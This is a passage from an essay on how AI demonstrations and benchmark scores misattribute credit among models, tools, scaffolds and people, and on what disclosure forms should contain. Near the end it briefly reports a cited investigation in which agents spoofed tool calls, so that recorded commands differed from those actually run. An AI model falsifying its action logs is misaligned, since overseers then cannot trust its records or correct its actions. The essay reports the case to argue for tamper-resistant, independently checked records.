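The finished compiler also relied on GCC to compile the code for the old 16-bit mode in which a PC with an Intel-type processor starts up. That code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version took up more than 60. The compiler didn't need this help for the other two processor families. Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video.

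These two kinds of help need different removal tests. Removing GCC from the computer would quickly show which functions the finished compiler lacks. It would show nothing about GCC's role in testing, because the agents had already fixed the faults it helped them find. Measuring that contribution would mean repeating the whole project without GCC, at a similar cost, and the agents might never get Linux to work.

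Carlini called the project a "clean-room" implementation, meaning that Claude had no internet access while writing it. In the software industry, the term usually means that the developers have not studied the original code. Claude had almost certainly seen the source code of several compilers during training, much as people who write compilers have usually studied others, so the term suggests more independence than the set-up could guarantee.

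Claude still wrote code for nearly everything a C compiler does, for three families of processors, and the result could build real software. Carlini acknowledged that even at its best settings, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC with every optimisation switched off. Part of the credit belongs to Carlini, who built the scaffold and devised the test that let the stuck agents make progress again, and to the people who wrote the test suites the agents worked through.

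### When a closer look raises the credit

Bloom's correction showed that the October announcement described only a literature search, but AI systems later did more with the same list of problems. According to a page that the mathematician Terence Tao started, AI tools helped move about a hundred Erdős problems into the "solved" column over the following months. Most of that help was again literature search, though in many other cases the models combined known theorems into a solution.

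Problem 728 is a well-documented example of a new proof. It concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains the result. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n, such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

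The sum a + b can exceed n by an amount that grows like the logarithm of n, and the division still leaves no remainder.

To prove it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro worked out an argument, Harmonic's Aristotle turned the argument into a formal proof, and the proof checker Lean verified every step. Kevin Barreto operated the two AI systems. An early attempt had answered an unintended, easier reading of the question, so people had to establish what Erdős probably meant. Having learned from Bloom's objection, mathematicians then searched the literature and found similar results proved by similar methods, but not this result.

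AI systems have since proved much more famous conjectures, but few results have such a clear list of the systems involved. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle share the credit for the proof, though working out how much each contributed would require their full exchange. Lean contributed none of the mathematical ideas. The argument would be just as valid without it, but somebody would have had to check it by hand.

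## How missing disclosure distorts judgements of capability

Programmers examined Cursor's browser within days, and Bloom quickly corrected the claim about the Erdős problems. Most demonstrations don't get such scrutiny, so a viewer who knows only the model's name will find it easiest to assume that the model did everything. This assumption can make the model look better or worse than it is. A single film can do both if tools produced its beautiful voice and its badly timed pictures.

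### Credit and blame in the wrong place

A viewer can credit the model with work that a tool did. For example, someone who admires the singing in FABLE may think Claude produced it, because the credit line doesn't mention Suno.

Hidden human help has the same effect. At a Tesla event, people remotely controlled the Optimus robots, and Quartz reports that only some of the guests learned this while they were there. Gene Munster, an analyst at an investment firm, later wrote "Fooled me". Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, complained that the tour guides had refused to say whether people were controlling the robots. Both men assess technology for a living, though two reactions don't show how common the mistake was.

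A viewer can also blame the model for a tool's flaw. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people talked to voice assistants and explained their ratings. The most common complaint was a robotic way of speaking, at 42.8%. The figure was 50.6% for a system in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies, while a separate speech recogniser and speech generator handled the audio. A user who knew only the name GPT-4o-mini could easily have marked it down for another model's voice.

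Flaws in a test can also distort judgements of a model's capability. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR noticed only after reading the records of runs that had gone surprisingly badly, then rescored them. Anthropic describes a similar problem, in which a brief spike in memory use can shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In both cases, someone who saw only the scores would think the model had failed.

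An improved speech service can make it seem that the language model has improved. Suppose someone posts a narrated story in spring and another in autumn, both credited to Claude, and only the speech service has changed. A listener who prefers the second story may conclude that Claude has become a better storyteller.

The evidence for this error is mixed. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people automatically expected human-like interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. But in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams* (2023), Westby, Radke and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived intelligence between a human and a robotic voice. Their participants solved a puzzle with a voice assistant's help, and its perceived intelligence depended on how helpful it was. They could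 try out its advice, which the audience of a film can't do, so the error is probably more likely among viewers than among users.

People can also rank two models in the wrong order when the models get different help, as could have happened when Gemini and Claude were compared in Pokémon. Using the same speech company for both models doesn't always prevent this. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners compared several companies' synthetic voices. The variation between voices within a system was 82% as large as the variation between systems for how human they sounded, and 73% as large for which voice people preferred in a conversation. Google's voices sounded almost equally human, while Deepgram's differed a lot. Two films could therefore get different ratings because their makers chose different voices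 from the same company.

Finally, people may expect a result to hold where the tool is missing, too expensive or forbidden. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that new tools and instructions can change what a system accomplishes, so evidence about one configuration may not show what another can do. A hospital that wants a similar spoken guide for its patients may not be allowed to send their records to an outside speech service. A student with $10 who wants to make a film like FABLE could afford about four Seedance takes at that film's average price. Neither would learn about these limits from a credit that named only Claude.

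### From one performance to general ability

There is little direct evidence about how audiences judge a model from a demonstration with several undisclosed components. No well-known experiment has shown people the same film with and without a list of its components and asked what the language model can do. The closest studies concern questions and answers, everyday tasks and news headlines, so applying their findings to films requires inference.

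Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about what a model's answer to one question implies about how it will answer another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it, so one correct answer evidently doesn't convince people that a model will get everything else right.

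People generalise from what they see a model do, and this can cause trouble. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve the hardest problems may trust it with all three. Users would give a weaker model that can do only arithmetic nothing else to do, so it would make fewer mistakes in practice. When the researchers applied their data to real models, they found that short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models in situations where mistakes had serious consequences.

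A system with several generative models makes this kind of error more likely, because its abilities can be even more uneven than those of one model. A ballad may combine singing from an excellent music model with lyrics from a mediocre language model. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they have seen evidence to the contrary. Someone with this expectation would take good singing as a sign of good writing, and perhaps of good arithmetic.

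*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with its accuracy fixed on each task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they updated their beliefs about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule, so a wrong first impression would take a while to correct.

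Biswas and colleagues suggest that a rational user would judge an AI afresh on each new task. That seems too strict when one model does all the tasks, because models that are good at one thing are often good at others. A user who has seen a model handle grammar well may be sensible to trust it somewhat more with travel planning. It is much harder to justify trusting Claude's writing more because of Suno's singing, but a viewer who doesn't know that Suno was involved has no reason to judge the two separately.

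Knowing that the parts are separate may not fully prevent misplaced blame. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use an AI tool less after seeing more errors, so a writer might give up on a useful language model because its speech service kept mispronouncing names.

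There is even less evidence about journalists and professional forecasters. Researchers do warn them about the problem. Digital Today's *Experts warn flashy humanoid robot stunt videos should be viewed with suspicion* reports their view that the important question is whether a robot can repeat a task reliably in varied surroundings. But such warnings don't show how often journalists and forecasters misjudge these videos.

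### What disclosure changes

The best evidence that people fill in missing details comes from news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" made people slightly less inclined to believe or share a headline, whether or not it was true and whether or not AI had written it. The effect was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labeling a headline as false.

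In the second experiment, some participants also read an explanation of the label. If it described AI as improving the style or writing a first draft, the label did not reduce their ratings. If it described AI as choosing the topic and writing the whole article, the label reduced ratings, as it did when there was no explanation. People who saw only the label had apparently assumed that AI did everything.

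"Made by Claude" also leaves out how much of the work the model did, so viewers may well assume it did everything. Altay and Gilardi found that assuming full automation made people more suspicious of headlines. With an impressive film, the same assumption would presumably make viewers think more highly of the model. That is still a guess, because the study measured belief in headlines, not beliefs about capability.

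More detailed disclosure can help viewers notice smaller uses of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a social media feed in which creators could record their prompts, their source images and the parts of a picture that AI had changed. Viewers reported becoming more aware of partial edits, but approving of a picture's disclosure didn't always make them trust the picture more. The study had only 15 creators and 15 viewers, and the pictures were about a war, a subject on which viewers care more about what happened than about what a model can do.

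Disclosure can also reduce funding. In August 2023, Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) estimates that the rule reduced the money raised by AI-related projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The losses were greater for projects that used more AI or disclosed it very enthusiastically, and smaller for those whose creators explained their use explicitly and credibly. Some backers may simply dislike AI, so these estimates don't measure how much disclosure changed backers' opinions of the creators' competence.

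These findings help explain why a human artist might play down a model's share of the work. One artist whom LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed recalled the backlash against an animation that had used AI only to adjust its colours. People who promote a model have the opposite incentive, because a list of outside services makes the model's share look smaller. An "AI" label on a film could therefore overstate or understate the model's share, so it helps to know what the person who wrote the label had to gain.

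### When a test asks too little

Taking away the tools creates the opposite danger. Someone who tests a model with a short prompt and no software around it may conclude that it can't do a job that users will soon have it doing. Serious elicitation is meant to prevent this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists the main techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

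- prompts that encourage the model to plan or break a task into steps;
- access to tools such as a command line or the internet;
- several attempts at an answer, from which someone or something picks the best;
- a scaffold that has the model revise its work;
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another.

According to AISI, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would.

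Sometimes an agent fails only because it lacks information about its setting. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces. Without a scaffold to explain the setting, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. The paper calls this "an information floor, not a capability floor", because the agents did not know what they could do there. With full instructions, the five best models completed 53% to 63% of the tasks. A manager who tried these models without the scaffold could easily conclude that none of them was ready for office work.

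A token budget can also be too small to show what a model can do. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual for hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million. Attempts at the full limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford larger budgets than many evaluators had tested.

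AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. The model would look nearly harmless to an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens. AISI notes, however, that METR's results suggest the pattern does not apply to all software tasks.

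Better scaffolds have made a large difference too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, in a simple loop and in the best scaffolds built by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in the simple loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. Anyone who tested new models only in the simple loop would have measured less capability than users could already get from older models in better scaffolds. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has too few hard problems left.

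METR compared scaffolds, the software that runs a model, and found no statistically significant difference in the time horizons of two models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop called ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

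These findings are compatible if elicitation helps mainly by supplying what the test had left out. METR's simple scaffolds already gave the models tools, a large budget and a loop to work in. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who wasn't there. Still, the scaffold can matter even in a well-equipped test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

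Understated results can also last a long time in print. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for academic papers whose results reflect weak prompts or missing tools. A doctor or lawyer who reads such a paper may take its low score as the state of AI, although the same model could have scored higher that day with better prompts or tools. Scores can overstate capability too. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks fitting it too closely to the benchmark.

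### Whether to judge the model or the system

One argument for assessing only the whole system, and not the model separately, is that people use systems, and what those systems do affects both customers and victims. A speech service, for example, costs little and takes a minute to connect. If nearly everyone can add a voice, a test without one describes a situation that hardly anyone will be in. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar argument when it criticises METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex. A reply to the essay pointed out that METR had tested both, but the criticism would have been fair if it had not.

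Choosing and directing tools is also an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the view of Morris and others that a system's performance and capabilities matter more than how it gets its results. They count knowing when to ask a human for clarification as a capability that a general system needs. A language model that picks the right music model, gives it a singable lyric and notices a missing verse has done real work. Discounting that work because another model made the sound would be like discounting a film director's work because the director never appears on screen.

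The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that researchers observe what a system does in particular contexts and summarise it, rather than observing a capability directly. Even the simplest test has a prompt, a length limit and software that delivers the answer. A model may therefore have no ability of its own, separate from any set-up, for an evaluator to uncover.

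Most of this is right, but it supports reporting what each part of the system contributed. If a capability is a summary of behaviour in different contexts, a result is hard to use without its context. Crediting a model for directing tools also requires this information, since Claude can get credit for choosing Suno only if Claude made that choice. Reporting the parts takes nothing away from the system. For example, telling viewers who sang in FABLE doesn't change the film.

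The argument based on cheap tools is weaker, because it depends on everyone keeping access to equally good ones. Services change their prices and retire their models, and some users can't send data to them. If a tool is as common as a keyboard, naming it takes the maker no effort.

The value of scoring each part separately is clearest in forecasting. In a hypothetical example, raters give a narrated film up to 50 points for its script and up to 50 for its voice. Over a year, films credited to one language model improve from 20 to 25 for script and from 20 to 45 for voice. The voice can gain only 5 more points, so if the script gains another 5, the total will be at most 80 the next year. Someone who saw only the total rise from 40 to 70 might expect another 30 points, for a perfect score of 100. A publisher who wants printed stories should ignore the voice score and expect the scripts to reach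 about 30 out of 50.

### Risk, purchasing and training progress

For risk assessment, the system is usually the right thing to judge. AISI tries to match its elicitation to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing with the best available scaffolds and treating any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The system can also include the person using the model. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for people who had only the internet.

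An assessor still needs to know what each part contributed to decide what to do about the risk. If a dangerous result depends on one outside service, that service can refuse the request. If it depends on a scaffold that works with many models, a leak of the scaffold could make all of them more dangerous, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Safety measurements also depend on the configuration. In ClawsBench, giving agents skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, and a separate set of general instructions lowered it again. A safety score for the model alone would not have shown either effect.

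A buyer should also start by testing the whole system. Gundlach and colleagues advise people who want to predict ordinary use to test the scaffold they will deploy, and people who want to know the most a model can do to try several scaffolds and take the best result. A clinic that buys a talking assistant gains little from learning how its language model does on a written exam. But the clinic still needs to know what the parts are, because they determine much of the price. Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens, as Vats and Golev found. The parts also determine which companies receive patients' data and which could withdraw a service. If callers dislike the assistant, the clinic needs to know whether to replace the voice or the model that writes the answers.

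The system's score misleads most when it is used to measure training progress. When Epoch AI retested key models after its February 2026 upgrade, their SWE-bench Verified scores rose significantly although nobody had retrained them. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the older results.

To avoid such jumps, AISI holds its set-up fixed when it tracks progress in hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Using this set-up, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. AISI acknowledges that the set-up understates what the models can do. To test how far they can get in a simulated attack on a company's network,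 it allows up to 100 million tokens.

A fixed set-up also introduces a bias, because newer models gain more than older ones from a large budget. A low budget can therefore hide some of the improvement from training. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within the budget limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

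## What a disclosure should contain

Readers can allow for AISI's low token budget because AISI published the limit along with the scores. People who watch a film credited to Claude rarely get comparable information. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for reporting benchmark results, and these are a good starting point for film disclosures, although they weren't designed for that purpose.

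### Forms for benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues, who object to comparing agents without naming the scaffold, want every agent benchmark submission to include a Harness Card. The card describes the scaffold in seven layers. They completed one for the best scaffold in their own experiment:

| Layer | What the card asks for | Their entry, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, what it can access, time and step limits | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
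| Tools | Which tools, how the model sees them, how errors appear | Only tools relevant to the task, structured error messages |
| Context | Maximum input, compression, memory | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarised, five relevant ones retrieved |
| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule and retries | Three attempts, can go back up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | What the logs keep | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
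| Verification | Checks on the output | Self-checks, full validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve | A list of allowed tools |

Zhang and colleagues also want anyone comparing models to use one scaffold throughout or to vary it deliberately, with at least two models in each of two scaffolds. The report would then include the variation due to models and to scaffolds, the number of times two models change places, and a measure of interaction called partial eta squared:

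η²ₚ = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error).

SS_interaction is the variation that comes from particular pairings, and SS_error is the variation between repeated runs. In the invented two-by-two comparison of narrated films, the interaction was 20 points. With nine films per combination and a standard deviation of 12, SS_interaction is 9 × 20² / 4 = 900 and SS_error is 4 × 8 × 12² = 4,608, so the measure is 900 / (900 + 4,608), or about 0.16. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure tends to be too high in small grids.

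The card would miss much of what matters in a film. It has no field for cost or discarded attempts, and it mentions people only where they approve an action. FABLE's makers could fill in every row without mentioning that anabology chose the song from fourteen takes.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a fuller list of five fields: the benchmark, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost and a count of each kind of failure. The settings include whether the score came from one attempt or the best of several, and the date of the run, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

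Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers against this list, from 0 to 1. The eight papers about agents averaged 0.38, and the four about older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and those zeros lowered their average considerably. The sample is small, and a single auditor scored each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, also lowers the agent papers' average. But those papers averaged 0.44 on that field, so leaving it out would reduce their overall score to 0.36.

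Every zero in the audit came from an omission in the paper, not a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore think software should write the record automatically, and they published additions of about 30 lines each that make two existing agents do this at the end of a run.

A scaffold can also change during a run. Gemini's, for example, gained a route planner partway through Pokémon. Gertler and colleagues propose five linked records to capture such changes: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start, each important change and who requested it, and the configuration and result at the end. They note that Claude Code doesn't produce the last three itself, but that they can be partly reconstructed from its logs.

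### How much the scaffold dictates

A list of parts doesn't show how much freedom the scaffold left the model. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested this with a graded series of five scaffolds. Claude Code had to choose 10,000 training examples from 665,000 for a model that answers questions about pictures. It had ten tries per session, and the session's score was the trained model's best average over eight tests.

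| Scaffold | Instructions | Mean score | Best score | Tries using a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | The task and the commands | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Light, strategies | An optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Light, papers | Optional summaries of published methods | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Heavy, self-research | Must cite evidence and state a hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
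| Heavy, adapt papers | Must adapt a published method each time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

The stricter scaffolds did not reliably help. One produced the lowest mean, and the other produced the best single result but also a session that scored only 32.6. The agent's behaviour changed most. Optional advice made it mention more strategies, but it mostly kept adjusting the proportions of data from different sources until the last scaffold forced it to do something else.

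According to the paper's summary, the agent composed its best method "without human design input". The agent selected and combined the techniques, but people had supplied it with summaries and required it to start from a published method. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting the strength of the scaffold with the score, which would reveal this help. A filmmaker could similarly state whether a skill suggested camera movements or fixed them in advance.

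### What developers publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers' model reports should say about tests of chemical and biological risk. The reports should list the elicitation methods and state whether the model had tools or a scaffold. For agents, they should also describe the scaffold, the tools and the setting in which the agent worked. They should give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the test brought out the model's full ability, since outsiders can seldom check this themselves.

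Developers vary in what they disclose. Google described Gemini's Pokémon scaffold in an appendix to a technical report. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable* says that Claude Fable 5 can work for days at a time when run in a harness such as Claude Code. That wording correctly applies the claim to the model and harness together, but it doesn't specify what the harness contributes.

Readers can't tell from the harness's name alone which instructions the model received. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic explains that Claude Code gives different models different standing instructions, and that the team had recently cut them by 80% for the newest models. Two people who report using Claude Code may therefore have run quite different scaffolds. Willison complained that Anthropic publishes the instructions for its chat product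 but not for Claude Code, and Wu promised to record this as a feature request.

### The launch video for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a three-minute video. In it, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team talks to the camera and mentions using Fable to edit the video. A day later Shihipar published an explanation and a set of slides, Claude Code's *How Fable edited its own launch video* (2026).

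The slides reproduce the opening prompt in full. Shihipar asked Claude to transcribe 17 takes, pick the best ones and join them with ffmpeg. Helper agents chose a take for each of the four scenes and wrote down their reasons. Shihipar had reshot the introduction, but the new take had a 5.8-second pause mid-sentence, so Claude used an earlier one. Claude also wrote seven colour treatments, and Shihipar chose from them.

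Designers supplied eleven still graphics. Claude rebuilt them as code in Remotion, animated them and exported them to Figma, a design program. The design team revised them there, and Claude updated the video to match. The first cut took minutes, but the whole job took four days and about ten re-renders.

On the first day, viewers knew that Fable had done some editing and that a camera had recorded Shihipar. Anyone who checked the model's documented outputs could also work out that other software must have cut and rendered the video. But viewers couldn't tell from the finished video who had designed the graphics, how many takes Claude had to choose from or how often people had asked for changes, so they could easily have assumed that a single request produced the whole film.

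The slides correct that impression, but they describe transcription with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a local computer, whereas the prompt asks for ElevenLabs' transcription service. The plan may have changed, and a run log would show when and why. According to the slides, Claude also checked its cut by transcribing it again and found "zero ums". Whisper often leaves out hesitations, so a person listening to the cut would provide stronger evidence.

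The closing credit attributes the footage to a camera, the taste to Shihipar and "everything in between" to the agent. It omits whoever wrote the script, and also the designers, even though earlier slides show their work in detail. The slides don't include the cost, the version of Whisper or a complete log, but they are still far more informative than the credit.

### What the law requires

The EU's main rules on labelling synthetic media are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Companies that provide systems for generating sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. People who use such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. If the work is obviously artistic or fictional, they only have to disclose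 that it contains such material, in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The Act set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, so the deadline for those generators depends on the Act as amended.

Article 50 requires a film's maker to disclose that something is AI-made, but not which AI made which part. The label "contains AI-generated material" could satisfy it whether Claude or a person wrote the script.

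Two other sets of rules come closer to requiring such a disclosure. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed their name and the system's name and version in the output, where feasible. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start to 2 August 2026. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require each generated file to carry hidden data that includes the provider's name or a code for it.

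Under either regime, a file from a speech service could identify the company behind the voice. But California's law doesn't cover text, so disclosures under it would not reveal who wrote the script. Neither regime requires the film's maker to collect these names into a parts list or to report human choices and discarded takes.

In its 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material in a work they want to register, to explain what a human contributed, and not to list the AI system as an author. Applicants therefore have to separate human work from machine work, but they don't have to say which machine-made parts came from Claude and which came from Suno.

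The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a more detailed standard for reporting benchmark results. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran their risk evaluations, including how they elicited the model's abilities. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

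Other documentation duties also apply only to particular systems. Gertler and colleagues note that the AI Act requires automatic logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems, including how their components fit together. They list laws in Colorado, South Korea and California with narrower duties, but find that none prescribes a common record of the scaffold.

In the United States, general laws against deception can apply when a company misdescribes its AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that the founder told investors that AI completed purchases that contractors were actually making by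 hand.

The Nate case, like a misleading demonstration, raises the question of who did the work. But such cases punish false or misleading claims that matter to customers or investors, and don't create a general duty to list components. A fan who posts a film with a vague credit is in a very different position from a company that uses such a film to raise money.

None of these rules requires the maker of an ordinary film to publish which system or person supplied each part. For now, this disclosure is mostly voluntary, unless a customer, competition or platform demands it.

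### A short form, filled in

The form below combines the benchmark proposals with the fields they lack. It describes an invented film, *The Tide Is Out*, a 90-second animation in which an old sailor explains why a boat can't leave until evening.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This system made this film once. No claim about typical results |
| Model | Claude Fable 5 (claude-fable-5), default settings, 12 September 2026 |
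| Scaffold | Claude Code, exact version in the log. One skill by the maker, which fixes the fonts and suggests camera movements |
| Native media | None |
| Called media | Narration from ElevenLabs, model eleven_v3, voice "Old Harbour" |
| Code and libraries | Claude's code draws every picture and computes the sound of the sea. Remotion and ffmpeg, versions in the published code |
| Human inputs | The idea, the line "The tide is out", the choice of voice, a recording of a harbour bell and three notes on the edit |
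| Attempts discarded | Five of six narration takes, chosen by ear, and two of three complete cuts |
| Cost | $23 for Claude, $2 for speech and three hours of the maker's time |
| Log | Public, with passwords and sign-in details removed. Covers everything except the bell recording |

The cost of Claude is easy to check from token counts. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% discount on input it has stored from earlier requests. If the film used one million new input tokens, three million discounted ones and 200,000 output tokens, the bill would be $10 + $3 + $10 = $23. This total includes the two discarded cuts, because omitting them would understate the method's cost.

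The entries let a viewer assign credit fairly precisely. Claude deserves credit for the animation and nearly all of the script, but the best-known line came from a person. ElevenLabs and the maker, who chose the voice and the take, share credit for the sailor's voice. Anyone planning a similar film can also see that this one took three cuts and a person who could listen.

"Native media" and "called media" need separate rows because a product name such as ChatGPT can cover both. The row for human inputs should describe what people decided, not just count their messages, because a count alone wouldn't show how much anabology's one note changed FABLE.

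### Secrecy, length and false entries

Companies may object that a form reveals trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues accept that describing a scaffold can expose design choices that a company considers proprietary. That is a reasonable objection to publishing every instruction, but a weak one to naming the model and the speech service or giving the number of takes. A company can also publish a hash of its instructions and show the text only to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the text since the hash was published.

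Keeping instructions secret may also protect companies less than they hope. Willison reads Claude Code's unpublished instructions by intercepting the traffic between the program and the model. A competitor could do the same, so withholding the instructions mainly keeps them from people with less time or skill.

The second objection is that a ten-row disclosure is too long. Few people will read it before watching a 90-second film, and most makers won't enjoy filling it in. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise format for evaluation results, partly because many readers find existing reports hard to use. A separate project with a similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), draws on a review of 52 papers. It avoids asking evaluators for information they haven't already published, because extra work has discouraged people from using earlier forms.

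That second approach would suit films less well, because makers often don't publish how many takes they discarded or where an idea came from. But the scaffold can automatically fill in the versions, the tool calls and much of the cost, so the maker would write only the human inputs and anything done outside the scaffold. The public credit can be much shorter, with a link to the form: "Script and animation by Claude Fable 5, voice by ElevenLabs, idea and final choices by the maker, third cut of three."

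The hardest objection is that a maker can lie. No disclosure form prevents this, and even an automatic record can be wrong. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident in which agents spoofed tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained spoofing, all on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the record where the agent can't alter it and comparing it with independent observations, because protected storage doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

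A specific entry is useful even if no one has checked it. A customer, journalist or court can compare "Narration from ElevenLabs, five of six takes discarded" with the bill and the audio files. Specific but unchecked entries may be enough for a fan film. A company that uses a demonstration to sell a product or raise money has more to gain from a false entry, so it should let an independent person inspect the full log and the original files.
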